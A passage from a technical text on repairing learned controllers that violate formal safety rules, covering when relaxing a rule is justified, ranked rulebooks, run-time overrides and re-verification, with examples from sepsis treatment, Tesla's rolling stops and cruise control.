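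A controller that seems to beat a physical limit has almost certainly exploited a fault in the simulator, but one that breaks a rule may have done nothing wrong if the rule is only a proxy for good behavior. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules for judging an automated driver, and two of them measure how closely the car follows a recorded drive. The paper labels these two as proxies with no legal or safety requirement behind them. A car could break one of them by passing a parked van on a slightly different line from the recorded drive, and still drive well.

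Many rules exist for more than one reason. A stop sign imposes a legal duty and also prevents crashes, so proof that rolling through is safe would address only one of those reasons. Doctors monitor blood pressure partly as a proxy for the blood supply to tissues, because pressure is much easier to measure. As Wieruszewski and Jozwiak (2026) explain in *Is arterial hypotension the real enemy in septic shock*, critically low pressure is dangerous because it compromises that supply.

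Some guidelines specify how firm each rule is. In *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international sepsis guideline, Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) separate strong recommendations, which suit nearly every patient, from conditional ones, where the right choice can depend on the patient's values, the circumstances or the hospital's resources. They warn that conditional recommendations are less suitable for rigid enforcement. A verifier applies a rule to every state in a set without room for judgement, so a conditional recommendation probably shouldn't become a hard rule.

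### The case for relaxing

A bad rule can do more damage in a specification than in a textbook, because a shield enforces it every time, while a doctor can depart from a guideline that doesn't suit the patient. The harm from an overcautious rule is also easy to overlook. The verifier reports only violations, so a controller that follows the rule passes the check even if the rule makes it give too much of a drug.

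Experts can get rules wrong, as they did with the ACAS Xu expectation about distant intruders. Some of the sepsis scenarios may also be too strict, since they have no agreed thresholds and clinicians often made the "unsafe" choice themselves.

A learned controller may also have found something better than established practice, which can rest on less evidence than an outsider would assume. In *Targeting and monitoring mean arterial pressure in critical illness*, MacKay, Piper and Docherty (2026) describe the evidence for a target of 65 mm Hg as limited, yet 12 of the 18 intensive-care consultants they interviewed in Edinburgh gave it as their standard target.

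### The case against

Suppose a controller has to obey 20 rules and breaks three. If the designers drop those three, the controller passes the check, although its behaviour hasn't changed. If they do this after every failure, every controller will eventually pass, so the check can't distinguish good controllers from bad ones.

Even careful designers tend to loosen a specification over several rounds of checking. The verifier flags the rules that failed, so designers re-examine those and rarely ask whether the rules that passed were too weak.

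A higher score from breaking a rule is not independent evidence for relaxing it, because training selected the controller for that score. If the reward omits the harm that the rule prevents, breaking the rule can raise the score even when it is a bad idea. The AI Clinician's high estimated value had this weakness, because its reward had no term for dangerous doses.

Extra simulation doesn't help much if the rule guards against something rare. If breaking the rule causes a disaster once in 100,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 test runs will show none. And if the simulator leaves out the hazard, no number of runs will reveal it.

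Designers therefore need evidence that can distinguish a bad rule from a bad controller. Three cases, none of which came from a formal check, show what that evidence or its absence looks like. Researchers noticed the first case in a readable model, doctors tested the second in clinical trials, and the third ended after meetings with a regulator.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one program, which produced readable rules, learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, although doctors know that asthma raises it.

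The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of them die with intensive care and 20% without it. Among all patients, the death rate is about 11% in one of the project's datasets. A model trained on the records would predict a 5% risk for patients with asthma and recommend sending them home, where 20% would die.

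If the designers had started from the rule "asthma never lowers the predicted risk" and a verifier had found that the model breaks it, the model's accuracy would not have justified dropping the rule. The doctors had acted on the rule by treating patients with asthma as high-risk, so the records couldn't show what happens to these patients without that treatment. The predictions would also have held for new patients from the same hospitals, because doctors there would have treated them the same way.

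The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum model. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor.) The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma error but had no way to inspect the networks for similar errors. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive aggressive care and so appear low-risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

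Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. The asthma pattern reappeared, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and proposed to investigate before editing those terms in the model.

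Researchers could settle such questions by withholding intensive care from randomly chosen patients with asthma, but as Caruana and colleagues point out, it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to get cleaner data. When nobody can ethically test a safety rule, keeping it is the cautious choice.

Whether relaxing a rule is justified also depends on the model's intended use. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) notes that the uncorrected model is good for health insurers. An insurer wants to predict deaths under existing care, and asthma patients die less often under that care. But a program that helps choose the care would change the conditions that made the pattern true.

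### Blood-pressure targets in intensive care

For blood pressure, doctors were able to run the experiment. Vasopressors raise the pressure but have side effects, so a target that is too high exposes patients to more of the drug for no benefit. Three large trials compared lower targets with higher ones:

| Trial | Patients | Lower target (mm Hg) | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEPSISPAM (France) | Adults with septic shock | 65–70 | 80–85 | No difference in deaths; more irregular heartbeats with the higher target |
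| 65 Trial (UK) | 2,463 aged 65 or over | 60–65 | Usual care | 41.0% died within 90 days, compared with 43.8% under usual care |
| OPTPRESS (Japan) | 518 aged 65 or over | 65–70 | 80–85 | More deaths with the higher target |

The 65 Trial comes closest to testing a relaxed rule. *A Machine-Learning Approach for Estimating Subgroup- and Individual-Level Treatment Effects*, a later analysis of its data, reports that mortality was 2.85 percentage points lower with the looser target, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.75 points lower to 1.05 points higher. The trial therefore didn't show that the looser target saves lives. But relaxing a rule mainly requires evidence that the looser version isn't worse, and these figures make an increase in mortality of much more than one percentage point unlikely.

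The OPTPRESS trial suggests that an overcautious rule can do harm. According to *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?*, the trial ended early because of excess deaths in the high-target group, which may have been caused by too much vasopressor. The other two trials found no such excess, and trials that stop early tend to exaggerate effects, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend an initial mean arterial pressure target of 65 mm Hg over higher targets for adults with septic shock. They now separately suggest a target of 60–65 mm Hg for patients aged 65 or over. The general recommendation is strong and based on moderate-certainty evidence, while the new one is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence.

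This is a good example of a justified relaxation, partly because it is so limited. The 65 Trial enrolled only older patients, and *The surviving sepsis campaign*, a paper on research priorities, adds that their doctors first judged that they had received enough fluid. In SEPSISPAM, among patients with long-standing high blood pressure, the share who needed kidney-replacement treatment was 10.5 percentage points lower with the higher target, so a lower target may not suit them. None of this supports leaving a pressure below 55 untreated, as in one of the AI Clinician's hazard scenarios. According to Prescott and colleagues, organs start to lose blood flow when pressure falls below roughly 60.

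Doctors in the 65 Trial aimed for a mean arterial pressure of 60–65 mmHg, but their patients averaged 67, compared with 73 under usual care. A learned controller that held every patient at 62 would follow that target more closely than the doctors did, and the trial didn't test the effects of doing so.

Translating the target into a formula also needs care. Prescott and colleagues say that nobody can hold the pressure at exactly 65 mm Hg, so clinicians should use a reasonable range, such as within 5 mm Hg. A formula requiring "always at least 65" would count a lot of good treatment as violations. Allowing the range makes the formula match the guideline without relaxing the guideline.

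### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla sent a software update to cars testing Full Self-Driving Beta, its driver-assistance system. It let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s) without stopping. Engineers had designed this exception deliberately, so it wasn't something a network had discovered. Tesla listed seven conditions for it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a filing with the US road-safety regulator:

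- The driver had switched the feature on.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any of these conditions failed, the car came to a complete stop. A reasonable engineering argument for such an exception is that a car travelling at 2.5 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² stops within about 0.6 m. Tesla also knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature in the 15 months it had been available.

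The record of no crashes is weaker evidence than it sounds. If there are no crashes in n rolling stops, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, which is about three crashes per 100,000 stops when n is 100,000. The filing doesn't give the number of rolling stops, or a crash rate for complete stops as a comparison.

The exception also relied on the car's own perception. If the system failed to detect a cyclist, it would classify the intersection as clear and roll through. A complete stop gives the system and the driver more time to detect the cyclist. An exception is especially risky when it depends on the component whose errors the rule guards against.

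Even excellent safety data would not have solved the legal problem. Rolling stops violate most state laws, as Green Car Reports noted, and a manufacturer can't exempt itself from a law by showing that breaking it is harmless. Tesla met the regulator on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable the feature through a recall of 53,822 vehicles.

Removing an exception from the software doesn't establish that the controller now obeys the rule. A year after Tesla removed the exception, it recalled 362,758 vehicles with the same system, and Fortune (2023) reports that the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour again included not coming to a complete stop.

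### Ranked rules

Sometimes a driver has to break one rule to keep a more important one. German traffic regulations generally forbid crossing a solid line but allow it in some situations, such as when something blocks the lane. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) also points to the doctrine of necessity, a legal defence for people who break a rule to prevent greater harm. Designers can handle such conflicts by ranking the rules, which avoids weakening any of them in ordinary situations.

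In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy call a ranked set of rules a rulebook. Each rule scores every possible run by how badly the run breaks it, and zero means full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above the limit. If all the rules are in a single order, designers compare two runs on the highest-ranked rule where the runs' scores differ. The run with the lower score on that rule is better, however badly it does on the rules below.

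In one example, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle. It can stay in its lane and hit the obstacle, or cross a double solid line and avoid it. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car should cross. When the lane is clear, neither choice causes a collision, so the car should follow the line rule and stay in its lane. Deleting the line rule would also let the car avoid the obstacle, but the car could then cross the line even when its lane is clear.

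The general definition also works when designers have ranked only some of the rules. Run x is at least as good as run y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that can pass an obstacle either by squeezing past within its lane, which leaves too little clearance, or by crossing the lane boundary, which leaves plenty of room. The car should squeeze past if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and cross if clearance ranks higher. If the designers haven't ranked the two rules, neither choice is better. The ranking is therefore domain knowledge that needs its own justification, and Censi and colleagues would ideally leave it to national regulations based on public debate.

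They also suggest learning some lower-ranked details from data, such as how much clearance local drivers leave, while keeping the safety rules fixed at the top of the ranking. Designers can then use what a controller has learned without letting it override a hazard limit.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit et al., 2026), a driving benchmark with 19 formal objectives, describes two incidents that show why the ranking of rules matters. A Waymo car swerved out of its lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. A Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which put the passengers' comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. Ranked rules would excuse the Waymo but not the Tesla, unless someone had ranked comfort that high. They wouldn't excuse a rolling stop either, because no higher-ranked rule requires one.

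A ranking is stricter than a set of weights. To score a run, Chang and colleagues give each broken rule 2^m penalty points, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. Breaking one rule therefore always adds more points than breaking every rule below it combined. For example, breaking a rule with three others below it adds 8 points, while breaking all three of those adds at most 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

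In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, by contrast, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) train a simulated car with weighted penalties. When an obstacle blocks the lane, the penalties for leaving the lane or the road fall to a tenth of their usual size, while the penalty for a collision stays the same. The lane penalty grows with the distance travelled, so if the other scaling factors are equal, ten metres in the wrong lane incur the same penalty as one step with a collision. Training could therefore trade a collision against distance in the wrong lane. The reduced penalties also take effect when the simulator's data show an obstacle ahead, whereas a car on a real road would have to recognise the obstacle itself.

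Strictly ranking rules can make a controller seriously break a lower-ranked rule for a tiny gain on a higher-ranked one. Suppose clearance ranks above lane keeping and its score counts every missing centimetre. A car would then drive 100 m in the oncoming lane to gain one centimetre of clearance. Designers can avoid this by setting a distance beyond which more clearance no longer improves the score.

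A controller can also cause the conflict that justifies breaking a rule. The car in the solid-line example had to cross because it was going too fast to stop. A controller that always drives too fast will often end up in this position, and the ranking will justify each crossing. Before accepting a crossing as justified, engineers should work backwards through the run, as they do when looking for the step into the losing set. If an earlier action would have let the car obey both rules, the crossing is still a fault in the controller.

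### Cruise control: measuring the brakes

In the cruise-control example, the rule against collisions isn't in dispute. The reported violation depends on an assumption, that full braking gives 5 m/s². This is the gap the car needs with different brakes, before and after the half second of gentle braking that lowers its closing speed from 20 to 19 m/s:

| Full braking | Needed at the start (41 m available) | Needed after gentle braking (31.25 m available) |
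|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² (wet road) | 66.7 m | 60.2 m |
| 5 m/s² (assumed) | 40.0 m | 36.1 m |
| 7 m/s² | 28.6 m | 25.8 m |

If full braking really gives 7 m/s², the reported state is recoverable and the violation disappears. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the car was in the losing set before the controller made its decision, and even full braking would end in a collision at about 12 m/s. In that case, either the controller made its mistake earlier or the specification should not have included that starting state.

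Setting the required gap equal to the available one gives the exact boundaries. Gentle braking in that first half second is safe only if the car can brake at about 5.8 m/s² or more. Below about 4.9 m/s², no action from the starting state can prevent a crash. Between those values, the original finding is correct and the controller is at fault.

The decision therefore depends on measurements of the brakes, not on the controller's reward. The average isn't enough, because a car that averages 7 m/s² may sometimes reach only 5 m/s². To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of stops reach 5.8 m/s², engineers would need 299 successful test stops in a row, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. The tests must also represent the conditions in which the car will drive, including worn tyres, heavy loads and rain. If the car can't reliably detect whether the road is wet, the designers have to assume the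 lower, wet-road deceleration everywhere.

Correcting the braking figure doesn't show that the controller is safe, either. Suppose the brakes do give 7 m/s², but the controller brakes at 2 m/s² for another half second. The car is then closing at 18 m/s with 22 m left and needs 23.1 m to bring its closing speed to zero, so it has entered the losing set one decision later than the verifier first reported.

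### Conditions for relaxing a rule

These conditions are a synthesis of the arguments and cases above, not a published standard:

1. The designers can say what the rule protects, and they have the kind of evidence that could overturn its particular backing. A legal duty needs a legal basis for the change, for example, and a physical assumption needs a measurement.
2. The evidence is independent of the controller's own reward and doesn't come only from cases in which people followed the rule.
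3. The new rule goes no further than the evidence, which may cover only certain patients, roads or ranges of values.
4. The change doesn't weaken a higher-ranked rule. If the reason for it is a conflict between rules, no earlier action could have avoided the conflict.
5. The evidence would persuade experts who don't know that the controller failed. Designers can test this by asking some who haven't seen the result.

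The lower blood-pressure target for older patients does well on all five conditions, although the evidence for it is still of low certainty. Dropping the asthma rule would fail the second condition, and allowing rolling stops would fail the first. The designers of the cruise control can't tell whether relaxing its rule meets the conditions until they have measured the brakes.

If a rule looks wrong but the evidence is incomplete, designers can keep enforcing it while they collect more. For the cruise control, that means a few hundred stops on a test track. Even with the evidence, they may need someone else's approval to relax the rule.

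## Choosing a remedy and combining several

The four remedies differ in what they guarantee and how soon they take effect:

| Remedy | Guarantee | Side effects | Run-time cost | Effort | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | None, unless a verifier then passes the new controller | Can change any action | None | New data or reward, training, repeated checks | Removes one violation and introduces another |
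| Local repair | The rule holds in the repaired region | Small with a patch, larger if shared weights change | None, or a small patch | Low for a decision tree, high for a neural network in a closed loop | Misses faulty regions that nobody found |
| Run-time override | The rule holds whatever the network does, if the model and sensors are right | Abrupt corrections and lost performance | A check at every decision | A model, a losing set and a safe fallback | Wrong model, or a correction that comes too late |
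| Revision of the knowledge base | None about real harm | Changes what every future controller may do | None | Measurements, trials or legal approval | Excuses a real fault |

An override can protect a system before anyone has repaired the controller, but it leaves the fault in place. Designers therefore often retrain the controller as well, which can remove the fault but takes longer and may not succeed.

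### A decision procedure

The following order of questions is a synthesis, not a published standard. It applies once the designers have ruled out a false alarm and a badly written formula. If the diagnosis shows that no controller can satisfy all the rules, they must revise the specification first. An override can't resolve that conflict, as the mine pump's static shield showed.

1. Is the system already in use? If so, the designers need protection before they have a repair. They can add an override, restrict where the system operates, or withdraw it.
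2. Is the rule a hazard limit? If it is, fewer violations aren't enough, and the designers need a guarantee for either the controller or the override. For a comfort preference, they might retrain with a penalty and accept a few remaining violations. A rule that merely looks wrong stays in force until the evidence meets the conditions for relaxing it.
3. Is there a trusted fallback? Without one, restricting or withdrawing the system is the only immediate protection.
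4. Are the controller's weights accessible? A company that buys a sealed controller can't retrain it. It can still add an override, or ask the supplier for a repair.
5. Can engineers verify the changed system? If they can, a repaired controller may no longer need the override. If the network is too large to verify, the override has to stay, because it is the only part with a guarantee.
6. How much time is there? A program may compute a local repair in seconds, while a clinical trial to test a medical rule can take years. Time usually affects the order of the remedies more than the choice between them.

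Of the systems described earlier, DeepRM can fall back on waiting and ACAS Xu on its lookup table, so an override suits both. The AI Clinician falls back on a doctor, which works only if the doctor has time to consider each recommendation.

### Why an override is rarely enough

*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) studies a learned controller paired with a safety controller that can override it. Before each action, the system simulates the learned controller several steps ahead. If the predicted run breaks the rule, the safety controller looks for a sequence of actions that begins with the learned controller's proposed action and keeps the rule. If there is none, it substitutes a different first action.

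A safety controller's check can take a lot of computing. In a driving test, the network chose an action in 0.0003 seconds, while the check took 0.39 seconds on average. The car needed a new action every 0.03 seconds, so the check would be too slow for a real car, which can't pause for the result as a simulator can.

Interventions can also make the controller worse at its task. Zhou and colleagues derive a limit on this loss for a run of H steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ be the probabilities that a run contains at least one, two and three interventions. If the original network was optimal for its task, then

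extra cost ≤ ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the loss can grow with the square of the run's length when interventions are frequent, but their bound is looser than necessary. The first term alone is a valid bound, because a run with no interventions has no extra loss and a run with any number of them has an extra loss of at most H. With H = 100 and probabilities of 10%, 5% and 2%, the first term gives 10, while the full formula gives 114, which is more than any run could lose.

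Reducing the share of runs that need an intervention reduces the maximum performance loss from interventions, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the looser bound. However, a network that learns to copy the override exactly will also copy its poor performance.

### Repairing the network with intervention data

Zhou and colleagues therefore compare two ways to learn from an override. Both need access to the network's weights but not to its original training data.

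The simpler method runs the network and the override together, records every state and the action actually taken, and trains the network to reproduce those actions. It repeats this until the override does not intervene in a batch of runs.

The second method starts from the safe runs that the first produces. It adjusts each run to bring its actions closer to what the original network would have done, while keeping the run within the rule. It then trains the network on the adjusted runs and checks again for interventions. The cycle ends when the network stops getting closer to the original.

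In the first test, a car with a weak engine had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit at the top. The original network took 83.8 steps on average but broke the limit. Copying the override produced a network that obeyed the limit but took 89.3 steps. The second method also obeyed it and took 84.9 steps, recovering 80% of the time lost by copying the override.

In the second test, a simulated car drove around a roundabout with a frictionless patch that the original network had never encountered. If the car slid out of its lane, it had to return within five seconds.

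| Controller | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no slippery patch | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 396 |
| Original | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| Original with override | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Trained to copy the override | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Trained to stay close to the original | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

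The original network never returned the car to its lane. The override did, but it slowed the car almost to a stop. The network repaired with the second method returned the car to its lane without the override and kept it close to the target speed of 8 m/s.

Zhou and colleagues then removed the slippery patch. The network that had copied the override still steered inwards where the patch had been and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane, while the other repaired network stayed in its lane. This is a good reason to test a repaired controller in ordinary conditions as well as those that caused the violation.

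Neither method proves that the new network is safe. In the driving test, each batch had only ten runs. Even if none of the ten has an intervention, the true intervention rate could be as high as one run in four, at 95% confidence. The override should therefore stay on until engineers have a proof or far more runs.

### Recoverability policy editing

An override that acts only at the edge of the losing set may leave the car in a state that its network can't handle. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) proposes a correction that returns the car to states where the original network is safe by itself.

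The network's feasible set contains the states from which its own actions keep the car safe. The recoverable set contains the states outside the feasible set from which some other sequence of actions could bring the car back into it safely. Suppose the cruise-control network always brakes at 2 m/s². At a closing speed of 20 m/s, it avoids a collision only if the gap is at least 100 m. A gap of 41 m is therefore outside its feasible set, but it is recoverable because full braking at 5 m/s² would use only 40 m of the gap. The car would re-enter the feasible set once the closing speed had fallen to about 2.6 m/s.

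The method leaves the original network unchanged and adds a second network that corrects its output. Two further networks estimate when the correction is needed:

- F estimates whether the original network would stay safe from the current state. A value near 1 means that it would.
- G estimates whether the corrected controller can return to the feasible set, and how quickly. It is higher for a fast recovery and zero if a collision comes first.

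The correction switches on when F falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1. It switches off only when F rises above 0.9, which prevents rapid switching.

In one simulated scenario, a car slowed for a red light as another vehicle pulled out from the side. The original network kept slowing and collided. The edited network accelerated during three corrections totaling 2.1 seconds and got past the other vehicle. Without either of the first two corrections, it would have crashed. Engineers would also need to check what the car did about the red light, because Guan and Li count only collisions and departures from the drivable area as unsafe.

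They tested the method on 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a simulation benchmark based on recorded city driving. For comparison, they retrained all of the original network's weights with reinforcement learning.

| Result | Original | Edited | All weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in the 1,464 scenarios the original handled safely | 1,464 | 1,451 (99.1%) | 871 (59.5%) |
| Safe in the 244 scenarios where it failed | 0 | 117 (48.0%) | 111 (45.5%) |
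| Unsafe scenarios in total | 244 | 140 | 726 |

Guan and Li report a 48% reduction in safety incidents. The net reduction is 43% after counting the 13 scenarios that became unsafe. The edited controller's average driving scores on the originally safe scenarios changed by less than half a point out of 100.

Retraining did badly partly because its training data contained only scenarios in which the original network had failed. Adding ordinary driving scenarios might have preserved more of the network's abilities, so this comparison doesn't show that retraining always does so much damage.

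The correction switched on in about 202 of the 244 scenarios where the original controller had failed. In 85 of those, the car still ended up unsafe, so detecting danger was not always enough. Some of these scenarios may have been unrecoverable by the time the correction began, or the correction may have been poor.

Guan and Li prove that their method keeps the car safe if both sets are known exactly and every disturbance leaves the car in one of them. The tested system uses neural estimates of those sets, so the proof doesn't apply to it. For a hazard limit, designers would still need a separate override with its own guarantee.

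### When a controller comes to depend on its override

If designers retrain a controller by trial and reward with an override switched on, it may never learn to follow the rule without the override. In the cruise-control example, the override raises any weaker braking command to 4.5 m/s². The network therefore receives the same reward whether it commands 0, 2 or 4.5 m/s², and training does not steer it toward the safe command.

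Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers on simulated pendulum and spacecraft-docking tasks, some with an override and some without. They then tested them with the override on and off. A controller depends on the override if its performance drops sharply when the override is off.

The table gives results for two-dimensional docking with PPO. Both overrides are Simplex designs. The explicit version uses a boundary that engineers worked out in advance, while the implicit version simulates the fallback controller to check whether it could still recover.

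| Override during training | Penalty for interventions | Docked, override on | Docked, override off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | no | 92% | 34% |
| Implicit | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Explicit | no | 85% | 83% |
| Explicit | yes | 88% | 89% |

Dependence didn't always develop, and its extent varied with the random starting point of training. The penalty reduced dependence, even at only 0.001 points for each step with an intervention, compared with 1 point for docking. Hamilton and colleagues found explicit Simplex the most reliable choice. They suggest that Simplex designs help because intervening late leaves the controller more freedom to explore.

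A controller's docking rate doesn't show how often it breaks a speed limit. Controllers trained with the explicit override and no penalty docked almost as often when the override was off, but they broke a speed limit on about 155 of 230 steps per run. Those trained with both the override and the penalty did so on about one step per run. Controllers trained with neither broke a limit on about 132 steps, so the violations were probably due more to the missing penalty than to the override. Designers should therefore count violations as well as completed tasks when they test with the override off.

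Hamilton and colleagues also tried recording the override's action as if the network had chosen it. With PPO and the explicit override, none of the controllers trained this way docked in two dimensions, even with the override on. They attribute this to too little exploration. PPO also assumes that the network chose the recorded actions, which wasn't true here. Zhou and colleagues' network could learn from an override's actions because they trained it to imitate those actions directly.

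The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, which estimates how good an action is, on the executed action rather than the one the network proposed. Otherwise, the critic credits the proposed action with results that the override produced. The textbook also suggests adding a safety loss or the size of each correction to the training objective, so that the network learns to propose safe actions.

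A controller's dependence on an override matters less if the override will always stay on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with an override need not reduce the performance a controller can eventually reach, provided that the override blocks every unsafe action, allows every safe one, and is the same in training and operation. In two simulated driving tasks, an override that checked each action by simulating a fallback manoeuvre prevented all violations during training, and the controllers earned at least as much reward as those trained by standard methods. However, the theorem guarantees nothing about the controller without the override.

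Training the controller with the override can also make them work better together. A controller trained without the override may keep proposing actions that the override blocks, which causes rapid switching called chattering. In simulations and tests with a small drone, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (*Safety Filtering While Training*, 2024) found that training with the override lets the controller account for it and improves performance. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise treats it as critical to use the same override in training and operation. *FAITH* (2026) goes further and includes no safety term in the task reward, relying on the override to keep the system safe.

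Other researchers want the controller to work without an override. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a control barrier function to correct actions during simulated training, and adds a reward term that favours actions needing no correction. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no override running. This is encouraging for small robots whose computers can't run an override fast enough. But the demonstration doesn't prove that the controller will always obey the rule, and removing the override also removes the guarantee it provided.

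### Cruise control: from violation to decision

In the cruise-control example, suppose the cars are already on the road, the designers have access to the network's weights, and nobody has measured the brakes yet. The rule against collisions is a hazard limit, and full braking is available as a fallback. The designers should add an override now, without waiting to find out whether the brakes can deliver the assumed 5 m/s².

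The override should use the wet-road figure of 3 m/s² until measurements are available. With a barrier function with γ = 1 and a closing speed of 20 m/s, the car would then start to brake lightly at about 87 m, which makes sudden braking in front of following traffic less likely. However, the car will keep a longer gap than it needs on dry roads.

Suppose the tests then confirm braking of 5 m/s² on dry roads but only 3 m/s² on wet ones, and the car can't reliably tell which it is on. The designers then have to make the specification stricter and assume the lower figure. Under that specification the reported state is already in the losing set, so they need to rerun the verifier to find the earlier decision that let the car get so close.

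Next, the designers can repair the network. It is small enough to verify, and the losing set has a simple formula, now p < v²/6, so they can fine-tune the network on counterexamples and ordinary driving until it passes. This method worked for ordinary networks in the ReachECO comparison. If they retrain by trial and reward instead, they should penalize both interventions and steps into the losing set. In either case, they should test each new version in a simulator with the override off.

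The override stays on throughout. If the verifier eventually proves that the network never enters the losing set from any permitted starting state, the designers can replace the barrier function with a filter that blocks only entry into that set. This filter never interferes with the verified network while the assumptions hold, but it can still brake if the network receives an input outside the range the proof covers.

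## Re-checking, approving and monitoring the changed system

Each remedy leaves the designers with a system that nobody has checked. Before releasing it, they have to work out which earlier results still apply, repeat the other checks and get the change approved. They also need a way to notice if the remedy fails in operation, as seems to have happened when Waymo tried to stop its robotaxis from passing school buses.

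### What to check again

| Change | Earlier results that still apply | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Guarantees of an override that doesn't depend on the network | Every rule, including those the old network obeyed |
| Local patch | Single-decision proofs for inputs the patch doesn't affect | Single-decision rules where the patch acts, and every closed-loop rule |
| New override | Single-decision proofs about the network's own output | The network and override together, and the fallback against every rule |
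| Weaker rule | A proof of the old rule, which also proves the weaker one | Whether the new rule still prevents the harm |
| Stronger rule | Proofs of the other rules | The new rule, and whether any controller can satisfy all the rules together |
| Weaker assumption | Counterexamples, which are still possible | Every proof that relied on the assumption, the losing set and the override's boundary |

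A patch needs a new closed-loop check even if it changes a single action, because the new action leads to different states. Suppose engineers patch the cruise control so that it brakes fully when the gap is 41 m and the closing speed is 20 m/s. Half a second later, the gap is 31.6 m and the closing speed is 17.5 m/s. With the old controller, the car would have been closing at 19 m/s, so it may never have reached this state. The car now needs 30.6 m to stop, which leaves 1 m to spare. If the unpatched part of the network brakes gently here, the car still enters the losing set, one decision later than before.

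Engineers should check the exact system that will run, including any patch and override. Not every verifier can handle every system, as Kresse and colleagues found when they couldn't certify a patched network, so it's worth confirming that the verifier supports a repair before choosing it. Rounding the weights to fit a smaller chip also produces a different network from the one that was verified.

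Engineers should retest ordinary performance after any remedy, not only after retraining. They should also hold back some counterexamples from the repair to test the result, because a network that handles the cases it was trained on may still fail on similar ones.

### Reusing part of an old proof

A proof about a neural network applies to one set of weights. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that existing complete verifiers start from scratch after even a slight change to the network. Their tool, IVAN, reuses some of the work from the earlier verification.

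IVAN works with verifiers that use branch and bound. These verifiers calculate a bound on the network's output. If the bound is too loose to show whether the rule holds, they split the problem into two cases, one with a particular ReLU on and one with it off, as Reluplex does. They repeat this until they have proved the rule in every case or found a counterexample. The splits form a tree, and the cases at the ends of its branches make up the proof.

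For the changed network, IVAN starts from the old tree and recalculates the bounds at the ends of the branches. It also removes splits that did little to tighten the bounds the first time. In a small example with four ReLUs, a fresh proof takes nine bound calculations. Reusing the old tree reduces this to five, and also removing the unhelpful splits reduces it to three.

The old tree affects only how the verifier divides the problem. IVAN uses the new weights to calculate every bound it relies on, so a badly chosen tree slows verification but can't produce a false proof.

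Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks whose weights they had rounded. On the ACAS Xu networks, it was 9.5 times as fast as the ordinary verifier after rounding to 16 bits, but only 3.1 times as fast after the coarser rounding to 8 bits. On image classifiers, the overall speedup ranged from 1.25 to 4.4 times. Retraining can change a network far more than rounding does, so IVAN may save less time after retraining.

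Sometimes engineers can skip the new check altogether. Suppose they change only the weights in the last layer, and let δ be the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Ugare and colleagues prove that the old tree still settles the rule if

δ ≤ m / (‖C‖ · η)

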